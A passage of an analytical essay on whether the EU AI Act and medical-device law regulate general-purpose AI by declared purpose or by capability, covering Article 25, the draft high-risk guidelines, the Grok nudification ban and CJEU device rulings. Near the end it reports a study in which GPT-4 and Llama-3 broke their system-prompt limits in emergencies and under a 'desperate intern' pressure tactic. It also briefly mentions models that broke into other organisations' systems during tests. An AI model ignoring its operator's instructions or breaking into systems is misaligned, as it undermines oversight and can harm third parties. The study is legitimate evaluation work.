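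The French text exempted small and medium-sized makers of general-purpose systems altogether. This protected European start-ups, but their customers, who might be just as small, would have lost the same right to information.

The Czech presidency kept the opt-out in the position that the Council approved in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under that position, the requirements would not apply directly to general-purpose systems. The Commission would first have to adopt a separate act specifying how to adapt the requirements to them.

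### Attempts to define a general-purpose system

The Council defined the systems these rules covered as those that the provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions", such as recognising images, answering questions or translating. The provider's intention therefore still determined which rules applied, even in provisions meant for systems without a particular purpose.

Uuk and colleagues objected that the definition was so broad it might include linear regression, a basic statistical method for fitting a line to data. They cited a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups said their systems met the definition and another 13% were unsure. In a 2022 paper, Gutierrez and co-authors had instead proposed defining general-purpose systems by what they can do. Under their definition, a general-purpose system can handle various distinct tasks, with or without adaptation, including some its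 developers did not deliberately train it for.

That raises the problem of what counts as a distinct task. Uuk and colleagues compare four ways of testing for generality, the simplest of which is to count the tasks a system can do. One proposal set the threshold at ten tasks from an official EU list, but no such list exists, and the lists that could be used differ widely in length. An American database of occupations has 19,500 task statements, while a shorter version groups work into about 300 activities. In the longer list, "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them are separate tasks. Developers could also design or describe a product to stay just below the threshold.

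Counting tasks does not show whether a system does them well. A crude autocomplete program could in theory finish a complex report, but the result would be useless. The paper's second test therefore measures performance with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Someone has to decide which benchmarks to use and what score is good enough. A developer that wants to avoid regulation also has a reason to understate what its system can do.

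Another possible test is how easily a system learns new tasks. A facial recognition system cannot draft a letter, whereas a large language model can often do an unfamiliar task after seeing a few examples, or none. This test comes closest to describing the recruiter's chatbot, although according to the paper, some systems without a fixed purpose do not adapt in this way. The last test is whether a system has emergent abilities, which appear as developers increase a model's size, data or computing power. Such abilities make it impossible to confine a system to a fixed set of tasks. They are also hard to predict, so a regulator could not infer from their absence that a system was narrow.

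Uuk and colleagues offer these tests as a starting point, without choosing among them. The final Act combines the first two by requiring that a general-purpose model be able to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it does not define a distinct task. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission added a rough numerical indicator. It generally considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate either language or, from text, images or video.

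### From Parliament's amendments to the final compromise

In the title of a 2023 paper, Claire Boine and David Rolnick compared fitting general-purpose systems into the Act to forcing a square peg into a round hole. The European Parliament responded to this problem with amendments, adopted in June 2023, that created separate duties for "foundation models", large models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets these amendments beside the Commission's and the Council's texts.

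These duties would have applied whatever a model's declared or possible purposes, so a provider could not have avoided them with a disclaimer about recruitment. Before releasing a foundation model, a provider would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have had to examine its data sources, test the model throughout development, write documentation for companies that built on it, and register it in an EU database. Providers of generative models would have had further duties, including publishing a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

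Parliament and the Council of the EU still had no agreed text on the subject when their negotiators prepared for a fourth round of talks that autumn. A Council note outlined possible areas of agreement on foundation models but contained no draft text.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules of this kind. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, so the Act should regulate applications. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing a model's capabilities and limits, and would face no penalties at first. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were start-ups trying to compete with the American companies.

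The three governments were right that harm usually depends on use. But their proposal would have helped the haulage firm less than Parliament's. The firm might learn from a model card that the model sometimes makes biased judgements, but the card would be much less likely to contain the details of data and testing that a high-risk provider has to document.

In December 2023, the negotiators reached a deal that kept binding rules for models but made them lighter than Parliament's. One of their drafts, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), exempted models with openly published parameters from all but a few of the duties. The deal also divided enforcement. According to a presidency note from the Council of the EU, national authorities would supervise AI systems, while the new rules for models needed more central oversight, which would come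 from a new AI Office, now part of the Commission.

### The chapter on general-purpose models

The resulting chapter applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. The duties begin with the model's release and do not require anyone to establish what it is for. Each provider must:

- write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request
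- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training

The 2021 draft lacked the second of these duties. If the haulage firm builds a screening tool on such a model today, it can require the developer to provide at least some information. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

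The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risks from the capabilities of the most advanced models, such as serious harm to public health or security across the EU. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance because of its capabilities or number of users. Critics dispute how well the number of training operations reflects what a model can do.

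Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the risks they must address include harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and threats to cybersecurity and fundamental rights. A list of sensitive uses would probably miss these risks.

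Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. As the European Parliament briefing explains, this does not give them the presumption of compliance that an official standard would, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models.

A provider that crosses the compute threshold only has to notify the Commission, so none of this amounts to a licence. The provider needs no qualification to start, and the Commission issues no approval that it could later withdraw. To stop a model from being sold, the Commission must find grounds and act, whereas a licensing scheme would require the company to make its case before selling the model.

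### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, including for refusing a request for information. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it. The Commission could therefore keep a model off the market much as a licensing authority could. But the model is lawful unless the Commission intervenes, so the outcome depends on how much the Commission can investigate.

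The AI Office unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office nonetheless moved quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the news site Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

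The first serious dispute is about models that are not yet on sale. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. In *AI must remain under human direction*, Constantin (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office is investigating both companies, and notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. The chapter's duties fall on providers that place a model on the market, which the Act defines as first making it available on the EU market, so a model still in testing may not qualify. Tying duties to release instead of purpose brought general-purpose models under the law, but it did not clearly cover a developer's own use of a model before release.

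### What the model rules leave to the rest of the Act

The new chapter does not solve the recruiter's case by itself, because it regulates the model and not the chatbot. The developer's information goes to the software company that built the chatbot, and a subscription alone does not entitle the employer to it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a complaint channel for companies that build on a model and find the developer's documentation inadequate. An employer that only types prompts would have to use the general channel for the public.

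The chatbot is a general-purpose system, and the Act has few rules specifically for such systems. Hermanns and colleagues found only one obligation that it explicitly places on the systems' providers, which is to mark synthetic content as artificial. They consider it unclear when the Act's other duties apply, particularly if a customer can use the system directly for a high-risk or prohibited purpose. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk purpose, and separate rules on changes of purpose determine whether the employer becomes the chatbot's provider by using it this way.

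## How lawmakers have extended purpose-based rules to general-purpose systems

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a customer can become a provider. The 2021 draft allowed this only when the product was already high-risk, so an employer that used an ordinary chatbot for recruitment would have taken on no new duties. The final Act removes that condition. The European Commission has since proposed treating broad marketing as evidence of a high-risk purpose, and Parliament and the Council have banned one kind of image-generating AI partly because of its capabilities. Two academics have proposed going further by binding a trained model to a purpose.

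### When a customer changes a system's purpose

Article 25 covers distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission lists the actions that can give any of them a provider's duties:

- putting their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
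- changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk

Suppose the forty-person haulage firm from the earlier example sets up an assistant inside its office chatbot and names it Applicant Screener. The firm gives it a standing instruction to score every CV from one to ten, and tells managers to use it for all vacancies. This gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose, so the firm must meet the provider's duties before any manager uses the assistant.

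A recruiter who types a single request is a harder case. The provider's documents define the intended purpose, and a customer cannot edit them, so it is unclear how a customer could change that purpose. On a broad reading, any high-risk use outside the stated purpose changes it. On a narrower reading, the customer must do something more lasting, such as writing a standing instruction or adopting the chatbot as its official screening method.

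The broad reading protects more applicants, but it almost removes the difference between misusing a product and becoming its provider. The narrow reading keeps that difference but does not cover a single prompt. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, with examples of when each of the three situations arises.

An employer that becomes a provider needs information from the company that built the chatbot. Article 25 requires that company, as the original provider, to cooperate, which includes supplying information and reasonable technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company that forbids its product's use in recruitment could therefore leave the haulage firm with all of a provider's duties and no right to the chatbot company's help.

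The firm could not demand information from the developer of the underlying model either, because a subscriber to a finished chatbot has no right to it.

Article 25 is still a purpose-based rule, because it shifts responsibility to whoever gives the system its sensitive use, regardless of the model's abilities. Its weakness is that this organisation often knows the least about the system and may not realise that it has become a provider. An authority would also struggle to find such a case, because an employer that doesn't know it has a provider's duties will not register the system.

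### Treating broad marketing as a high-risk purpose

Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, authorities would look at how a provider presents its system in the instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, sales materials and technical documentation. If a provider presents a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" without consistently limiting its use or excluding high-risk uses, the Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The provider would then have all the duties for a high-risk system, even before any customer used it.

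The office chatbot would probably qualify, because its maker advertises it for writing, research and analysis of every kind. The Commission would apply the rule in particular where a high-risk use is feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do, and a chatbot that can compare two hundred CVs in a minute fits that description.

A provider could not avoid a high-risk classification by excluding a use in its terms of service if its examples or product positioning promoted that use. For example, if the terms forbade ranking job applicants but a help page showed a manager uploading CVs and asking for a shortlist, the chatbot would still be high-risk. To stay outside the rules, the provider would have to describe the chatbot's limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials.

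DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's note for clients, explains that tools limited to structuring CV data, detecting duplicates or planning interviews may fall outside the high-risk rules. The company could permit those recruitment tasks in every document and exclude scoring, filtering and ranking people.

A company that makes such an exclusion loses customers if its sales staff can no longer pitch the product to HR departments. According to DLA Piper, many providers of general-purpose systems market them for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises providers to avoid promoting high-risk uses unless they intend to sell a high-risk system.

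A company can still avoid the high-risk duties by ruling out the ranking of job applicants in every document, even if it knows that some employers ignore the exclusion. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers point out that under the draft, foreseeable misuse does not by itself form part of the intended purpose. The French presidency's 2022 text was stricter, because an exclusion did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. Paragraph 12 also concerns only how the provider describes the system, so it does not require the chatbot to refuse when a recruiter asks for the ten best applicants.

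Under this classification, a provider that cannot or will not exclude these uses would have to prepare for every sensitive use, including those that none of its customers had chosen. Hacker, Engel and Mauer raised the same objection to the French text. Many companies might prefer to exclude everything on the list and sell a separate, fully documented product for recruitment. This would be good for applicants if employers bought it, but bad for them if employers kept using the cheaper chatbot.

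The guidelines may also not survive a legal challenge. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A chatbot company could rely on the words "specific context" in the definition of intended purpose. The Commission would presumably reply that a product intended for every context is also intended for the sensitive ones. A practical advantage of the Commission's reading is that providers gain nothing by describing a product's purpose vaguely.

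The draft is not binding, but Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, expects national authorities to start from the Commission's interpretation, so a company that departs from it would need to keep a record of its reasons. The Commission extended its consultation by a month, to 23 July 2026, and promised a final version by the end of the year, but had not published one by early December.

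If the Commission adopts paragraph 12 unchanged, a system's classification will still depend on the purpose its provider declares, but failing to exclude high-risk uses will count against the provider. The system's capabilities will matter only as evidence of which uses a broad description covers. The paragraph applies to systems, not models, so a developer that sells access to a model but has no chatbot of its own would not become the provider of a high-risk system under it. For a general-purpose chatbot without consistent limits on its use, however, the paragraph would in practice come close to regulating the product by its capabilities.

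### Who sets the purpose, the provider or the user

DLA Piper argues that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot defines its intended purpose "in the regulatory sense", because the user decides what to do with it. A user who chooses a high-risk purpose may therefore take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

This premise is a sensible description of who controls a chatbot in practice. The employer knows that the vacancy is for a warehouse job and that the ranking will decide who gets an interview, and the chatbot company knows neither. But the premise conflicts with Article 3, which defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends. It also makes the provider's brochures and instructions almost irrelevant to general-purpose systems, although the Act names them as the evidence of purpose.

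DLA Piper considers that the draft guidelines largely confirm its view, but it also describes paragraph 12 as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. These positions are hard to reconcile. If the chatbot's marketing has already made it high-risk, the recruiter has not turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one, so that part of Article 25 does not apply. The employer is then a deployer, and the chatbot company remains the provider.

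The two provisions fit together better if an authority applies them in sequence. It would first read the provider's materials. If these described the system's uses broadly and without limits, the provider would be responsible. The authority would go on to ask whether the employer had changed the purpose, but only if the materials consistently excluded recruitment. Article 25 still leaves some uncertainty, because it refers to a system that "has not been classified as high-risk". A chatbot company that ignored the guidelines and classified its product as not high-risk might argue that this was enough to pass responsibility to the employer, although that reading would reward companies for getting the classification wrong.

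### The recruiter's case under current law

Suppose the software company launches its chatbot in January 2028, after the high-risk duties have begun. A month later, the recruiter pastes in the two hundred applications for the warehouse job and asks for the best ten. This is a high-risk use, and the exemption for preparatory work would not apply because ranking the applicants involves profiling them. The recruiter could not avoid the rules by splitting the task either, for instance by having one AI tool summarise each application and another sort the summaries. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini read the draft to mean that authorities would treat the combined tools as a single system.

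The dispute is over who has the duties.

| Reading | Chatbot company | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Draft guidelines, with the chatbot sold for any office task | All the duties of a high-risk provider | A deployer's duties, such as trained oversight and informing applicants |
| Draft guidelines, with ranking excluded in all materials | No high-risk duties, and no duty to help the employer if the exclusion is clear | All the duties of a high-risk provider if the prompt changes the purpose, otherwise none |
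| DLA Piper's premise that the user defines the purpose | No high-risk duties, but a duty to help the employer unless it ruled out high-risk uses | Probably all the duties of a high-risk provider |

If the company is responsible, it tests the chatbot once for thousands of employers and can send all of them the same correction. The employer only has to supervise the recruiter and watch the results.

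If the employer is responsible, each of those thousands of employers must separately test a product whose design it cannot inspect. A provider must also complete its assessment before first use, which is unrealistic when a recruiter needs only ten minutes to write the prompt and read the answer. An employer that understood the law would forbid the practice, but one that did not would carry on as before, and the high-risk rules would give its applicants no protection, just as under the 2021 draft.

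What happens to applicants may therefore depend on the chatbot company's marketing, which they have never seen. Two people could apply for similar jobs and be ranked by equally capable chatbots, only one of which had been tested for the task.

Different authorities may also judge a system's maker and the employer using it. In the text of the 2026 amendment that negotiators agreed that May, the Council of the EU gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising systems, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying model. National authorities would still supervise employers that use these systems, as well as chatbots built on another company's model. If the AI Office decided that ChatGPT's materials excluded recruitment and a national authority disagreed, an employer could get conflicting answers about its status.

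### Grok and the ban on intimate images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok edited pictures of women, and sometimes children, and posted the results publicly. Regulators in several countries intervened in January, and X restricted the feature. Later that month, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

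The case exposed a weakness in any ban that depends on a declared purpose. xAI offered Grok as a general assistant, and its usage policy already forbade pornographic depictions of real people. A law against systems intended for making such images would have covered dedicated "nudification" apps, but probably not Grok. The makers of those apps would also have had a reason to rename them photo editors.

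The EU was already amending the AI Act, but the Commission's November 2025 proposal did not ban nudification systems. National governments added a ban to their negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament had a similar provision, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *European Council Adds AI Nudification Ban to AI Act Proposal*. The agreed text justifies the ban by the widespread use of such systems, without naming Grok. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

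A provider violates the ban by selling a system intended to make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Like the rest of the Act, this part of the ban depends on the system's intended purpose. The provider of an app that makes nude images with consent must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent.

The other test applies whatever purpose the provider declares. A system fails it if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user features, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. An inspector could check for such an outcome by entering requests that users are likely to make and seeing whether the system repeatedly complies. A single strange image would not be enough, nor would an image that a user could obtain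 only after significant technical modification of the system. Rewording a refused request does not count as modification.

The agreed text lists safeguards a provider could use, including removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and responding to complaints. These are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. If Grok produced such images today, xAI would have to show that its filters worked and could not rely on its usage policy alone.

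Deployers have a narrower duty, because they violate the ban only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited material. A design studio that edits product photographs with a poorly protected image generator does not violate the ban, although the generator's provider does.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). People can complain to the authorities or go directly to court (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*).

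The ban does not cover some of the images that made the Grok case notorious. Many users had asked for pictures of women in bikinis or underwear, but the agreed text excludes realistic, partially nude images from the ban if they reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. This provision would therefore not prohibit a system that produced only such images. The ban may also not apply to private individuals, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Criminal law and other national laws may still apply to them.

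Freely downloadable systems are another difficulty because, although the ban covers them, their makers cannot add a new filter to copies people have already downloaded. Under the agreed text, which corrections are reasonable therefore depends partly on how the provider distributes its system. Providers of dedicated apps may also be hard to reach. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services.

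This second test departs further from intended-purpose regulation than paragraph 12 does, because a provider cannot avoid it by describing the product carefully. It is still not a model-level rule like a training-compute threshold. The ability to make the images is lawful, and the agreed text preserves the freedom to develop it. A provider violates the ban by selling a system that has this ability but lacks adequate protection against one specified harm. A small image generator could therefore violate the ban, while an enormous text-only model could not, because it cannot make pictures.

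The test suits harms that lawmakers want to prevent altogether, and is less helpful for uses they want people to carry out properly, such as ranking job applicants. Ranking applicants is a foreseeable and reproducible result of an office chatbot, but a safeguard that blocked all rankings would also stop lawful ones. Violations would also be harder to detect. A sexual image of somebody who did not consent is wrongful in itself, and an inspector can often recognise one by looking. A list of ten applicants may be fair, and the inspector would need many rankings and a good deal of information about the applicants to find out.

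### Binding a model to a declared purpose

In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose a larger change. They argue that lawmakers should require whoever trains a model to define its purpose, and should restrict the model's use to that purpose.

The idea comes from data protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not then process them in ways incompatible with those purposes. A hospital that records patients' voices to study depression could not simply pass the recordings to an employer. But if it trains a model on the recordings to detect signs of depression, and the finished model contains no personal data, data protection law may not apply to the model, and the hospital could sell it to a company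 that screens job applicants. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the original purpose to keep limiting how the model may be used after it is sold or shared.

Under the AI Act, a declared purpose mainly determines which duties apply, and a customer may put an ordinary product to a new use if it accepts the consequences. The purpose limitation proposal would make that new use itself unlawful and would bind everyone who held the model, from the developer to the employer.

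For a specialised model such as the hospital's, this would add protection that the AI Act does not provide until somebody builds a high-risk system. The purpose is known before training starts, so a regulator could compare later uses with it. The rule is much harder to apply to the recruiter's chatbot. If its developer could declare "general assistance" as the purpose, the restriction would exclude nothing, but if the law required a specific purpose, it would in effect ban general-purpose models.

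As a compromise, a legislature could let developers declare a list of permitted purposes and add to it after an assessment. A developer might permit drafting, translation and programming but exclude judgements about individual people. The employer's ranking would then be unlawful unless the developer had assessed the model for recruitment. If each addition also needed official approval, the developer would in effect be licensed for only some uses.

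The *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020), which predates ChatGPT, takes up the objection that nobody can identify every relevant purpose when designing an AI system. One of its examples is GPT-2, an early language model that others could train further for specialised tasks. The response still supports requiring organisations to specify purposes and get fresh consent from the individual for a new one, but considers this insufficient without additional measures. Getting fresh consent is practical for an organisation that knows whose data it holds, but a developer that trained on much of the public internet would have to contact people it cannot identify.

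Experience with data protection also gives reason for caution about compliance. In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, Biega and Finck (2021) concluded that systems could technically use much less data than they do, although common practice seemed at odds with both principles. They also found obstacles to putting the principles into practice. A restriction on models would have some of the same problems, and the added difficulty that people can copy a model. A developer that runs its model on its own servers could monitor requests and block those outside the declared purposes, but once it has published the parameters, it can no longer see what anyone does with them.

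Of all these changes, purpose limitation comes closest to a model-level rule, because the duty begins with training and still applies wherever the model is later used. But it also depends more on purpose than the AI Act does. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule would let a hospital use a model and forbid an employer to use an identical copy, while a limit based on training compute would treat both copies the same.

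## Medical chatbots as a test of purpose-based rules

Medical-device law relied on a manufacturer's stated purpose long before the AI Act did. The EU's 1993 directive on medical devices defined a device by its manufacturer's intended purpose, as stated in the label, instructions and promotional material. The AI Act now defines an AI system's purpose in much the same way. American law on medical devices also depends on the manufacturer's intention. Courts and regulators have therefore had decades to decide how to treat a product that can do medical work but whose maker denies that it is for medicine, as is now the case with most chatbots.

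A product classified as a medical device must carry the CE marking before it is sold in the EU. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and traditionally authorises each one for a specific use. A product outside the definition does not have to meet these requirements, even if patients use it every day.

### A brain recorder that was not a medical device

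BioSemi, a Dutch company, sold a system called ActiveTwo that recorded electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Hospitals take similar measurements to diagnose patients, but ActiveTwo's main users were researchers, particularly in cognitive science. BioSemi's website said the product was "not designed or intended to be used for diagnosis or treatment of disease", and the company sold it without the CE marking. Brain Products, a competitor whose own system carried the marking, sued, arguing that ActiveTwo needed certification because a doctor could use it for diagnosis, regardless of how BioSemi marketed it.

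The directive's wording gave Brain Products some support. Its list of purposes included investigating "a physiological process", without the word "medical", and recording brain signals does that. But in November 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that BioSemi did not have to certify a product it had not conceived for medical use. According to the law firm Covington (2012), the court reasoned that the directive was about *medical* devices and referred throughout to patients, while ActiveTwo's test subjects were healthy volunteers. The court also cited a later amendment, which stated that general-purpose software does not become a medical device when a hospital uses it.

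A rule based on capability could have covered many products. A lawyer quoted in Building Better Healthcare's *Court ruling on medical device classification closes regulatory loophole* (2012) thought a literal reading might have made toothbrushes and false nails medical devices. The law firm William Fry reports that Paolo Mengozzi, the advocate general who advised the court, thought companies could not market products designed for research if the directive covered non-medical purposes.

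Covington points out that the ruling does not make clear what happens if a manufacturer labels a product for research and then sells it to a hospital for treating patients. Mengozzi would have treated any product that is solely medical by nature as a device, regardless of its label, but the court did not address this point. His exception would not cover a chatbot, because a chatbot can also do non-medical tasks, such as writing a speech.

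Mengozzi expected his exception to matter rarely, because hospitals normally buy only certified devices. A purpose test can work for hospital equipment partly because a manufacturer that wants to sell to hospitals has to declare a medical purpose and accept the duties that follow. People who ask a chatbot about a rash don't look for a CE marking first, so a chatbot company loses little by disclaiming medical use.

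### Prescribing software and blank wristbands

In the next important case, the manufacturers wanted their software to count as a medical device. Philips sold a program for intensive care and anaesthesia. A doctor entered a patient's data and the drug they planned to prescribe, and the program checked the dose, possible interactions with other drugs, and any reasons not to give it. The program already had the CE marking, but France required a second, national certificate. Philips and Snitem, a French trade association, challenged the requirement because EU countries may not create extra obstacles for a certified medical device. The French government replied that the prescribing function was only a kind of database.

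The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* favoured the manufacturers. The court held that software is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a specifically medical purpose, so use in a hospital is not enough. Software that compared a particular patient's data with a proposed drug met this test, even though it never acted on anyone's body. The court contrasted it with software that only stores records, gives the generic name of a drug or displays the warnings from the drug's own leaflet. Official guidelines that the court relied on compare this second kind of software to a digital library.

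When a product contained both medical and non-medical software, only the medical modules needed the CE marking, and the manufacturer had to identify where they began and ended.

This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot. If a user asks what ibuprofen is, the chatbot works like a library. If the user then pastes in a list of their medicines and asks whether ibuprofen is safe, it does much the same job as the Philips program. Both answers come from the same model, possibly seconds apart, so the company has no separate medical module to certify.

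There is still a strong argument that a general chatbot is not a medical device. In *When Does Stand-Alone Software Qualify as a Medical Device*, Minssen, Mimler and Mak conclude that the manufacturer's intended purpose remains the most important factor in deciding whether software qualifies. They note that the regulation that replaced the directive still excludes general-purpose software and software for lifestyle and well-being.

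On 2 July 2026 the court added a condition in a case about hospital wristbands. German authorities had alleged that a company's blank identification wristbands were medical devices because of its advertising, which included a claim that medication errors were the third-leading cause of death. The court held that this claim was only background, since the company described the wristbands' actual use as identifying patients. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a product now counts as a device only if its manufacturer intends a medical purpose and the product objectively performs a medical function.

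*Is my product a medical device?*, a commentary on the judgment by the law firm Sidley, applies this to AI. A tool that transcribes a consultation or drafts a referral letter may be administrative, while one that ranks possible diagnoses or suggests a dose is more likely to be a device. Under the judgment, an exaggerated advertisement cannot turn a wristband into a medical device. The judgment does not help when a product performs a medical function but its maker denies a medical purpose, because a device must meet both conditions.

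### Intended use and off-label use in the United States

The American statute covers articles "intended for use in the diagnosis", cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. The FDA can look beyond the manufacturer's statements to establish intent. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile of Harvard explain that the evidence can include the product's design, the circumstances of its distribution and the manufacturer's knowledge of how customers use it. A disclaimer counts as evidence but is not conclusive.

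American doctors may generally use a lawfully marketed device for a purpose the FDA has not authorised, which is called off-label use. The manufacturer generally may not promote that use, but the FDA largely leaves the practice of medicine to doctors. A doctor who uses a device off-label does not become its manufacturer. The AI Act is stricter with customers, since an employer that gives a system a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties.

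American law can allow this freedom partly because a trained professional decides how to use the device on the patient and is answerable for mistakes. A person who asks a chatbot about chest pain at home has no such protection. This use is not strictly off-label, because the chatbot has no authorised medical use to depart from.

Congress has also excluded some software for health professionals from the definition of a device. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, describe how the FDA has applied this exclusion. Software can qualify for it if it offers recommendations based on general information and shows the basis for them, so that a doctor can decide independently. It counts as a device if it gives a specific instruction about diagnosis or treatment, does not show the basis for its advice, or gives advice in an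 emergency that leaves no time to check it. The FDA has indicated that decision-support software for patients and carers is also a device and in most cases subject to regulation. The maker of a consumer chatbot therefore cannot rely on this exclusion, and the chatbot's status depends on whether the maker intends it for medical use.

### Testing whether a chatbot stays within its purpose

Weissman and colleagues tested whether a language model would keep to these criteria for unregulated software when told to. They used the 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. In the prompt, they told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it, and that it could support a professional's judgement but not replace or direct it. They also warned that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction would break the rules, especially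 in an emergency.

The researchers then gave the models scenarios from five fields of medicine. In each one, they first asked for advice on preventive care and then described an emergency: a cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they pretended to be a desperate intern who did not know what to do, a tactic they had chosen in advance to get around the instructions. They repeated each scenario five times, which gave 25 responses per model to each kind of request. In another round, they added 48 examples from the FDA's guidance to show the models what they could and could not say.

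The table gives the share of responses that the researchers classed as device-like.

| Request | GPT-4, instructions only | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, instructions only | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Desperate intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The preventive-care figures refer to final answers. In a few cases Llama-3 began to give device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal.

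Both models followed their instructions for routine questions but often broke them in emergencies, where the FDA's case for regulation is strongest. The intern's plea was mostly unnecessary, since GPT-4 gave specific instructions in every emergency without it. The 48 examples did not reduce the rate of device-like answers in emergencies, and Llama-3 gave the intern such answers about twice as often with the examples as without them.

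A device-like answer can be a good one. In the overdose scenario, GPT-4 recommended calling the emergency services, starting CPR and giving naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. A bystander could do all of this, and someone might die if the chatbot refused to answer. Other advice, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, was suitable only for a clinician. Weissman and colleagues considered all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but this is hard to reconcile with their own examples, in which Llama-3 recommends aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, although aspirin treats neither.

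These models are two years old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better, so the percentages are weak evidence about the chatbots people use today. The study also covered only two models and one style of instruction, and a company can restrict its product in ways that a prompt cannot, such as further training or filters. The device-like answers also did not make either model a device in law. But the experiment does show that a written purpose can fail to control a general-purpose model's behaviour, even when it is part of the model's instructions.

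General-purpose models can now attempt the kind of task at issue in the BioSemi case. *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy* tested several of them on children's electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). It warns that using the models for this purpose may trigger medical-device rules they are not designed to satisfy.

### How ChatGPT Health describes its purpose

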